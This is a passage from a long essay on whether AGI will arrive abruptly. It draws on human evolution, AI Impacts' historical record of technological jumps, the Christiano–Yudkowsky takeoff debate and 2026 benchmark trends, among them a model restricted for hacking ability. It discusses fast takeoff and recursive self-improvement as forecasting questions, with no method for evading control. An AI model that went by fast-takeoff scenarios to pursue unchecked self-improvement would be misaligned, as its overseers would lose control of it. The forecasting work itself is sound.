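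## Human cognition as a test case

People who argue about AGI cite human cognition more often than any other case, because it is the only known example of a general intelligence appearing. The human lineage split from that of chimpanzees about six or seven million years ago. There are now more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

### Degree or kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin called the gap between human and animal minds "immense" but "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He argued that memory, curiosity, imitation and reason all exist in other animals, at least in an early form, so the human versions had weaker precursors. He allowed that a few powers, such as abstraction, might be unique to humans, but said these could be by-products of other advanced faculties, which came mainly from long use of a highly developed language.

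Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, take the opposite view. They accept that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as "larger than" or "the same colour as", but hold that only people reason about relations between relations, whatever the things look like. For example, a young child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

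The discontinuity they describe is between living species, and they grant that there are "no unbridgeable gaps in evolution". *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and the other species in between are extinct, like the contemporaries of LUCA, so a wide gap between the surviving species does not show that the change happened quickly.

Much of the dispute is about whether animals have a concept of sameness. In relational matching, an animal sees a pair such as AA and has to choose BB over CD, or sees EF and has to choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have passed versions of this test. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without this concept by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the one it was shown.

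Entropy measures this variety. A display of n different icons has an entropy of log₂ n, so the entropy is 4 for sixteen different icons, 1 for two different icons, and 0 for any number of identical icons. An animal that relies on variety should therefore struggle to tell a different pair from an identical pair, because their entropies are close. In 2001 Fagot, Wasserman and Young found this pattern in two baboons. When the samples shrank from sixteen icons to two, the baboons fell to chance on "different" trials but did as well as before on "same" trials, while the performance of two human volunteers hardly changed.

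Analogies between unlike things are harder for an animal to solve without understanding them. In 2008 the only evidence that animals could solve them came from one chimpanzee, Sarah, who in 1981 had apparently judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin is to a tin opener. Nobody had repeated the result. When researchers retested Sarah on geometric analogies, they found that she was counting how many features differed within each pair. The best evidence for abstract rule learning in animals was a 2002 study of tamarin monkeys, which was retracted in 2010 after a Harvard inquiry found that the data did not support its findings.

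Two hooded crows in Moscow later provided better evidence of analogical reasoning in animals. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, trained them only to match items that were physically alike in colour, shape or number. The team then mixed in relational trials, in which nothing in either test pair physically matched the sample. Every choice on these trials earned a mealworm, so the crows could not learn the answer from the reward. In the first session of each test, they chose the relational match in 56 of 72 trials.

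This undermines the idea that animals pass only after long training on the task itself. The objection about variety remains, because a crow that only distinguished "no variety" from "some variety" would make the same choices. Smirnova and colleagues also warn that crows may not process relations as people do. They think the earlier training probably gave the birds a broad concept of sameness. This fits a suggestion by Wasserman, a member of the team, in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) that animals may lack the experiences that prepare children for relational thought.

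Apes do well on some other tests of reasoning. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025) reports that chimpanzees changed their first belief when the evidence against it was stronger than the evidence for it, and kept it when the evidence against it was weaker. Whether such abilities are weaker versions of human reasoning depends on how we describe the function. Crows can tell that two things match, but there is little evidence that any nonhuman animal reasons about roles, such as "owner" or "tool", independently of how things look.

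Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepts that much of this gap is real and asks whether it comes from external symbol systems. The people who take these tests have used words such as "same" for years. If Lupyan is right, part of the gap comes from what people learn from one another.

### Language in one step or many

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky make the boldest case for a sudden change. They reduce grammar to one operation, Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can be merged again. "Read" and "books" make "read books", which can join "will", and so on without limit. The result is a nested structure, so in "instinctively, birds that fly swim", "instinctively" modifies "swim" even though "fly" is nearer.

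Merge seems to have no halfway version, since an operation either can apply to its own results or cannot. Berwick and Chomsky therefore propose that a small rewiring of the brain produced it in a single person between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. It would have improved thought before people used it in speech.

Martins and Boeckx objected in 2019 that an operation can be simple to describe and still need several biological changes before a brain can carry it out. In 2020 de Boer and colleagues concluded that several mutations with smaller effects are more likely than one with a large benefit. The single mutation would spread more readily if it occurred, but it is very unlikely to occur.

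Even a single mutation would have changed the species only gradually. By the standard formulas of population genetics, a mutation that gives a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of surviving. If it does survive, it takes roughly 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years, to spread through a population of 10,000. The mutation would also have needed something to merge, so Berwick and Chomsky's account assumes that word-like concepts already existed.

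Other researchers look for earlier stages of language in animals. *Utterance evolution*, a 2026 review, describes chimpanzees and bonobos combining calls in ways that change or add to their meaning. Chimpanzees use single signals as infants and rely on combinations as adults. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), crows trained to peck at brackets placed one pair inside another in about 40% of their responses, about as often as children aged three to four did. Rey and Fagot replied in 2023 that chains of learned associations could produce the same sequences, and nesting two pairs of brackets is in any case much simpler than using grammar.

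Penn and colleagues prefer a coevolutionary account. They argue that nested sentences are no use to an animal without nested thoughts, whereas an ape that could reason about causes and about its rivals' plans would benefit even if it never spoke. Thought and language would then each have made improvements in the other more useful. In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), Terrence Deacon included the brain in this feedback loop. Once groups depended on symbols, children who learned them easily did better, so brains adapted to language, while languages adapted to what children could learn. Such feedback can accelerate, but each round of genetic change takes a human generation.

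Miyagawa and colleagues argued in 2025 that the capacity for language is at least 135,000 years old, because living human populations began to separate about then and all of them have it. Their estimate narrows Berwick and Chomsky's window but is consistent with either account.

### What skulls and tools record

Speech leaves no fossils, so the physical evidence comes from brains and artefacts. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei and counting a sample. In 2009 her team estimated that the human brain has 86 billion neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because the cells are larger too, whereas the same increase makes a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kg, while a primate brain with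 that many should weigh roughly what ours does.

By neuron count, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, only bigger, with about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. But neuron count doesn't measure wiring, and it can't explain human abilities by itself. An African elephant has more neurons than a person, about 257 billion, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. One species of pilot whale seems to have more than twice as many neurons as people do even in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of human reasoning.

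The extra neurons were added slowly. Püschel and colleagues found in 2024 that brains in the human lineage grew mainly by gradual increase within species, contrary to what punctuated equilibria would predict. A threefold increase over three million years is about 0.0009% per generation, assuming 25 years a generation. That is about a fifth of the conservative rate that Nilsson and Pelger assumed for the evolution of the eye.

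In Africa, signs of modern human behaviour such as art, ornaments and fine bone tools appear one at a time, at scattered sites, over more than 200,000 years. Blades and ground pigment come early, for example, and barbed bone points date from about 90,000 years ago. Archaeologists used to see a clearer break, which many called the human revolution, because these signs seemed to appear together in Europe about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that this was an illusion produced by looking mostly at Europe, where modern humans arrived late and brought their skills with them.

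Later finds have mostly supported them. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, people were using pigment and bringing in obsidian from dozens of kilometres away by about 300,000 years ago. Shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are more than 140,000 years old. Some of these practices also disappear from the record and return much later, which does not look like a single new ability developing steadily.

There may still have been an acceleration, much earlier than the supposed revolution. Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the distinct procedures needed to make stone tools over 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, no method in their sample needed more than seven. After that, the number rose as high as 18. They interpret this as the point when people began to depend on techniques that nobody could have worked out alone. The increase began before *Homo sapiens* existed and took hundreds of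 thousands of years.

### Culture that accumulates

*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, examines techniques of that kind. Henrich argues that people dominate the planet more because they inherit a growing stock of knowledge than because each person is clever. His examples include European explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia ate nardoo, a fern that is poisonous if badly prepared, without following the local methods that made it safe, and most of the party at the final camp died.

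Henrich's account requires people to be unusually good at copying, and they are. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. According to *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (2025), apes that watch a tool in use notice what it does and then work out their own technique. People copy the technique itself, even when they cannot see the reason for it. This is a good way to learn how to prepare nardoo, though it looks foolish in a puzzle experiment.

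A small improvement in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer. Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives an example based on work by Lewis and Laland. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for 1/(1 − p) generations on average. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles that from 10 to 20. The same formula, which rises steeply as p approaches 1, applies to neutrons in Fermi's pile.

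In a model Henrich published in 2004, there is a true threshold. Everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight. Average skill then changes each generation by

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how widely copies vary. If α is eight times β, skill grows only in groups of more than about 1,670 people. If α is seven times β, about 620 are enough. A group of 1,000 would therefore lose its skills in the first case and build on them in the second, even though its members copy only slightly better.

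Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that the archaeological record does not show the link between population and technology that such models predict. A commenter on Ngo's post argues that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might rise smoothly even if each one has a sharp threshold. Ngo grants the point but thinks copying matters more where one skill depends on another.

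If Henrich is broadly right, human cognition had precursors of every kind, and a modest improvement in one of them had disproportionately large effects. The change was slow when measured in years, and looks abrupt only compared with how little the brain had changed.

### From apes to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases an argument about AI on that disproportion. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he suggests that the difference between people and chimpanzees hints at a threshold in general intelligence, as if it were a machine that gains most of its power "once the last gear is added". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the reasoning in more detail:

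1. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so most of the difference must lie in better mental algorithms.
2. Natural selection, which has no foresight, found those algorithms without the task getting much harder. It did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to us as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
3. Brains grew as they improved. A brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had been worth little, a more efficient brain would have shrunk.
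4. So modest improvements in design can bring very large gains in ability, and AI developers may come upon improvements of this kind.

This argument is about how much ability each improvement adds, so the archaeological record doesn't undermine it. Modest changes could produce large gains in ability even if evolution made them slowly, and AI developers can make changes much faster than evolution can.

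Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that chimpanzees are a poor guide because evolution did not select them for usefulness. It favoured apes that survived and bred in a forest, where skill at technology or at passing on knowledge hardly mattered. In a passage Ngo quotes, he infers that a few simple changes might well have greatly improved a chimpanzee's skill in such areas. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so they should find comparable changes early, and weaker systems should already be valuable.

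Rohin Shah defends this in the comments on Ngo's post with a hypothetical example, in which a physics student takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of their physics background. The student's progress shows a leap in algebra but not in physics, the subject they were actually trying to learn.

Christiano's reply is a good reason not to treat the history of apes as a forecast, but it relies on the claim that small changes can unlock large abilities. The remaining dispute is whether developers will find those changes as soon as they become available. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement, because a whole field can spend years looking in the wrong direction while the gains from the right one build up. Steady optimisation does not guarantee steady progress either, since the small networks described earlier improved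 abruptly while their training procedure stayed the same. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that if evolution produced human intelligence soon after starting to select for it, intelligence may be easier to build than the long history of life suggests. This makes the reply less reassuring.

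In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson attributes the gain to culture, which brings only minor benefits until it has enough support from language, free hands and wide travel. He argues that no great advance in the design of the individual brain is needed to explain what followed. AI Impacts reports his view that language and cultural evolution came from several modest brain improvements. Hanson adds that whatever appeared first in humans did not immediately let the land support more of them, but made the number it could support grow faster. He expects advanced AI to depend similarly on a vast stock of knowledge, which many developers would build up together, so no single team would leap ahead of the world in weeks.

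This is a strong objection to the idea that a single machine becomes brilliant when someone adds the last component. It does not show that progress must be smooth, because Hanson's own explanation contains a threshold, though it places that threshold in the group instead of the single mind.

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this gain cannot happen again. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it, so the first species that could pass on its learning had a great deal to gain. AI developers already train each new model on humanity's accumulated writing, so they have no comparable loss to recover.

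Yudkowsky had considered this possibility and doubted that people are near the limit. Humans pass on skills slowly and badly, through years of talk and practice, while AI systems could copy themselves thousands of times and transfer a complete skill from one to another. He accepts that our ancestors crossed a threshold but thinks we may be only 10% or 0.03% of the way over it, rather than 99%. Nobody has a way to measure this. In Henrich's formula, the benefit of more learners grows only with the logarithm of their number, so perfect sharing might add less than Yudkowsky expects.

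Hanson also considers those who fell behind. Societies that came late to farming and industry could still gain a good deal by copying the pioneers. Chimpanzees could not copy people well enough to gain anything from human culture, and their own long ancestry did not help them. If AI systems began to accumulate knowledge faster than people could absorb it, the outcome would depend partly on whether people could still learn from them, as late industrialisers learned from Britain.

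## Whether technologies jump ahead of their trends, and whether AI has

A defender of the argument from precursors might point to technology rather than apes, because engineers plan and natural selection does not. Inventors start from existing designs and somebody has to pay for each improvement, so progress should tend to come in small steps. The research group AI Impacts collected historical records to check whether it does.

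AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. At that rate, it would take 100 years to get from 600 to 800. If a new invention takes it to 800 now, after only five years, the jump came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump "robust" if it judged the earlier trend regular enough for the jump to stand out.

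They examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. Twenty of the trends contained jumps of ten years or more, 88 in all, but most of these came in records so sparse or erratic that nobody could say what the next value should have been. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
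| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
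| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the choice of measure. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The telegraph was therefore not a jump in the speed of sending long messages.

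The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends on the shape of the earlier trend. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it. But Royal Navy warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve, on which size would have become infinite in the late 1860s, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing toward that singularity. On many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

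### What the large jumps had in common

Several of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold on some other measure. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the aeroplane would have been six years ahead of the trend if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, but it could not fly nearly far enough. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and the first one with the range to cross without stopping was four times as fast as the best liner.

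The missile is a purer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to get across was bound to break the record for the fastest crossing by a huge margin, even if rockets had improved in tiny steps. It cut the time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Someone could have predicted this jump by tracking the speed of rockets, but not by tracking only the Atlantic record.

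Both cases count against step 2 of the argument from precursors, the claim that what builds up gradually does not arrive as a discontinuity. The aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic had many weaker predecessors that had improved gradually, yet it was 351 years ahead of the trend on the measure that mattered militarily.

Other jumps came from unusual demand. The German army wanted a gun that could frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted poor accuracy and a small shell. Such a gun may have been feasible for years before it was worth building. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* for a long-distance passenger trade that never had enough customers.

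Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

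Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not cause one in syphilis deaths, and the printing press mainly made book production grow faster, reducing its doubling time from 104 years to 43. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no jump of ten years.

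### Nuclear weapons

The largest jump in the table, nuclear weapons, is also the one people most often compare with AGI. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015).

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from half the power of TNT to twice its power, doubling about every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT would take about eleven more doublings, or roughly 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and arrives at about 7,000 years, and other ways of extending the trend still give more than 3,000.

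Two physical facts made a jump in explosive power almost unavoidable with nuclear weapons. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to run. Together, these facts rule out a nuclear bomb only slightly better than TNT. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that even after centuries of low-budget research, the first nuclear weapons would still have been very powerful.

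Money and timing mattered too. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and a bomb was already worth an enormous effort by the time anyone understood that it was possible. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. If governments had known about fission for fifty years, they might have built the factories slowly, and other countries might have noticed.

Cost shows no such jump. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts puts the price of TNT at about $10,500 a ton. The later nuclear bombs of 1945–46 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including the cost of the whole project. This comparison slightly overstates the relative cost of nuclear bombs, because the price of TNT leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 nuclear weapons, they cost about a tenth as much as firebombing, according to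 *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason why cost might change smoothly. People search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, so they find small gains early and leave no large one to be found later. The bomb gives this idea only modest support. Nothing in physics required its cost to be close to that of TNT, so the smoothness may be a coincidence. Even with a smooth cost trend, a city whose defences assumed that an attacker needed hundreds of aircraft would have been unprepared for the bomb.

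Grace adds that people who compare AI with nuclear physics generally have in mind a pile of uranium going critical, as Fermi's did in Chicago. That analogy is about feedback within one system, whereas the 7,000-year figure describes how the first bomb compared with older explosives. Either pattern could hold for AI without the other.

### What the record implies for AGI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large jumps are very rare in general and finds no convincing argument for expecting one around AGI, although it treats the question as open. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps when it wrote this. After the longer search, Grace said large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

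How common large jumps are depends on whether you count years or progress. In the trends studied, the chance of a large robust jump in any given year was about one in a thousand, but those jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. If AGI is a level of capability that AI will reach sooner or later, 14% is the better starting point for estimating the chance that AI will reach it during a jump.

The researchers picked the trends by hand, looking for jumps, and offered the public rewards for good suggestions. Twelve of the 38 trends had a large robust jump, but AI Impacts says that because of this selection, the share can only be an upper limit for trends in general.

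I still would not dismiss the study on that basis, because AGI is not a randomly chosen technology either. Many people would have nominated it for the list.

However, AGI is a matter of overall performance, which has jumped less often than single features have. The record supports calling jumps in technology "uncommon, but not freakish", and doesn't allow an estimate much more precise than that.

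One reason AI Impacts also considers for why AGI might be special is that whoever builds one system can copy it cheaply, so the world could go from none to millions. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player spreads across many machines, but on each it replaces a slightly worse one, so on this view copying can enlarge a jump but not create one.

The argument from uneven skills deserves more weight than AI Impacts gives it. A machine can replace a person in a job only when it is good enough at everything the job requires, and by then it may be far better than people at some of it. AI Impacts answers that this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. But two of the ten events in the later study were such cases. Aeroplanes were already fast when they gained the range to replace ships, and missiles were already fast when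 they gained the range to replace aeroplanes. The better reply is that machines usually start by helping people with part of a job, which spreads the change out.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel separates two hypotheses that often appear together. The first is that AGI will arrive suddenly, with little time between systems far below human level and systems at that level. The second is that, after AGI arrives, capability will rise explosively to far beyond human level. AI could approach human level gradually over decades and then improve explosively, or it could reach human level suddenly and stay there. The history of technological jumps is mainly relevant to the first hypothesis.

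Christiano doesn't expect AGI to arrive suddenly. Many companies are competing to build useful AI, so he argues that before any very powerful system there should be one almost as good, already at work in the economy. In 2018 he predicted on this basis that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so neither doubling is close and the prediction remains untested.

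Yudkowsky expects AI to have a fairly small effect on total output until late in its development, partly because regulation and slow-moving industries keep it out of much of the economy. He accepts that some measures, such as a language model's prediction error, may follow a smooth curve, but he denies that anyone can tell from the curve when a new ability will appear.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on, because they expect mostly the same things to happen before the critical period. They did disagree about how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. In late 2021 Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score, though neither solved the hardest problem. The result was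 at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should have moved to about two to one in his favour. It is weak evidence for jumps, though, because steep but steady progress would also have led to a gold-medal score.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more systematically. It fits eight curves to each of four measures of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models have five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The curves include a single straight line, two separate lines for older and newer kinds of model, several smoothly accelerating curves, and a hyperbola with a singularity at a finite date.

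A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so the team scored each curve on how well it predicted later data. They fitted the curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The best forecasts for these three came from using one line for ordinary language models and another for the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models made a one-off jump to a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Grace noticed the same combination in older technologies.

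WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Its tight limits on attempts and tools may have kept models from using the skills that developers were training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

The team could not settle the exact form of the acceleration, because several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well on any one measure. Suppose, for example, that an index rises by 8 points a year for one year and then by 16 a year for eighteen months, so that its half-yearly values are 0, 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32. A smooth quadratic curve passes within about one point of all six values. Two years after the last of these values, the index's broken line reaches 64 and the quadratic about 82. But over the period already observed, the two are so close that ordinary noise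 in the scores is enough to hide which is right.

The cause is just as hard to isolate. Within a few months, developers gave models more computing time per question, trained them more heavily with rewards for correct results, and had them write out their reasoning. These changes also suit programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and the three accelerating measures consist largely of such tasks.

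Progress on METR's time horizon measure looked like it sped up in 2025, but without a large jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that a big increase in reward-based training might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but it did not. The horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run.

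Then forecasts began to prove too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous best model. But the uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain over two and a half months could have been anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold.

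### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest candidate for a jump by a single AI model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that its ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

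Seven months is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, but AI could hardly ever meet that requirement. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time of METR's horizon. At that pace, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or a factor of about a billion. Even with the older doubling time of 210 days, it is a factor of roughly 170,000. Measuring jumps in years suits cathedrals and ships, whose trends moved slowly. In a fast-moving field, a jump of seven months can be large compared with the time people need to react, for example when they have to repair software before an attacker reaches it.

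Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index also shows improvement speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated in November that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the speedup.

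Model size is an alternative explanation. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Anthropic's earlier Opus line, and a larger model can bring a one-time gain, after which the old trend resumes from a higher level. The *Great Eastern* was a jump of this kind, resulting mostly from Brunel's decision to build a bigger ship.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a mixture fits well: a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, as dprkay acknowledges. The two readings will take time to separate. METR's trend line rises by 29 points a year. If that is double the old rate, dprkay's version implies about 24, a difference of only five points after a year. Anthropic withheld most of the underlying data, so outsiders have little else to go on.

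Later models kept improving. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because Mythos did well at speeding up the training of a small language model.

### Test scores and open problems in 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, rose even more steeply. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored below 1%. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup by November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

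Such a rise does not require a jump in ability, because a hard test can hide gradual gains until models come close to passing it. The thirty-point gap between Astra's two results also shows how much the score depends on the software around the model.

Progress on open problems in mathematics is harder to explain away, since nobody designed them to test AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, compared with a previous record of four in one year, and more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

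This counts as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' method. At most 31 of the problems were solved in those 34 years, or less than one a year, so the 32 solutions that arrived in half a year represent at least 35 years of work at the old pace. The jump of more than 34 years is moderate by AI Impacts' standard, and it came from many separate results, not from one event. The results also did not all come from one easy trick. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results in the previous decade.

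The best comparison may be the flight of 1919. AI had been getting better at mathematics for years, but on problems that people had already solved, so the list of open problems got no shorter. The list began to shrink quickly when models became good enough for research, and the effect was larger because models are easy to copy. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and in October posted solutions or progress on 372 of them.

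Christiano can point out that weaker but useful systems came before every one of these advances. Yudkowsky can respond that a smooth curve of test scores did not let mathematicians predict which half-year would be remarkable. Neither observation tests Yudkowsky's main claim, which is about a threshold that AI may not have reached yet.

### Work outside the benchmarks

Ordinary work shows much less sign of a jump. In METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models' weakness in work that calls for judgement extended beyond designing tests to scoring philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. Newsroom America connects this weakness to training, since it is easy to reward a correct proof and hard to reward a good choice of research topic.

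*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The benchmark-based horizon for the best models of September is 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

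The errors in METR's human times that ErnestScribbler considered are much too small to explain a gap this large. Familiarity with the code could explain more of it. METR's outside contractors were many times slower than its regular maintainers, so a task rated at an hour on a benchmark might take a company's staff a few minutes. Naam's benchmark figures are also converted from the capabilities index, not measured directly.

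Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. If nobody could have done 15% of what employees asked for, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That would shorten the horizon at every date, but it would not by itself explain why the gap is growing.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. That standard is another threshold, so gradual gains may not show until a model passes it.

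## What AGI is built from, and whether society adapts alongside it

AI has all three kinds of precursor. Its ingredients include electricity, computer chips and the written record.

Some of the parts AGI is built from were first made for other uses. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw video games, and the chips turned out to be good at training neural networks. In 2012 a team in Toronto used two gaming cards to train the image-recognition network that set off the current boom. People wrote most of the text on the internet for one another, but it suits language models well because they learn by predicting the next word, so nobody has to label the data. Erden (2025) notes in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that this text accumulated worldwide over decades.

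Today's AI models also had weaker predecessors. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Many larger networks followed, leading to the present models.

People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly can accept all of this. The precursors would matter more if they also limited what AI can become. For example, if AI can only rework what people have already produced, its progress may continue to depend on human progress.

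### AI as a cultural technology

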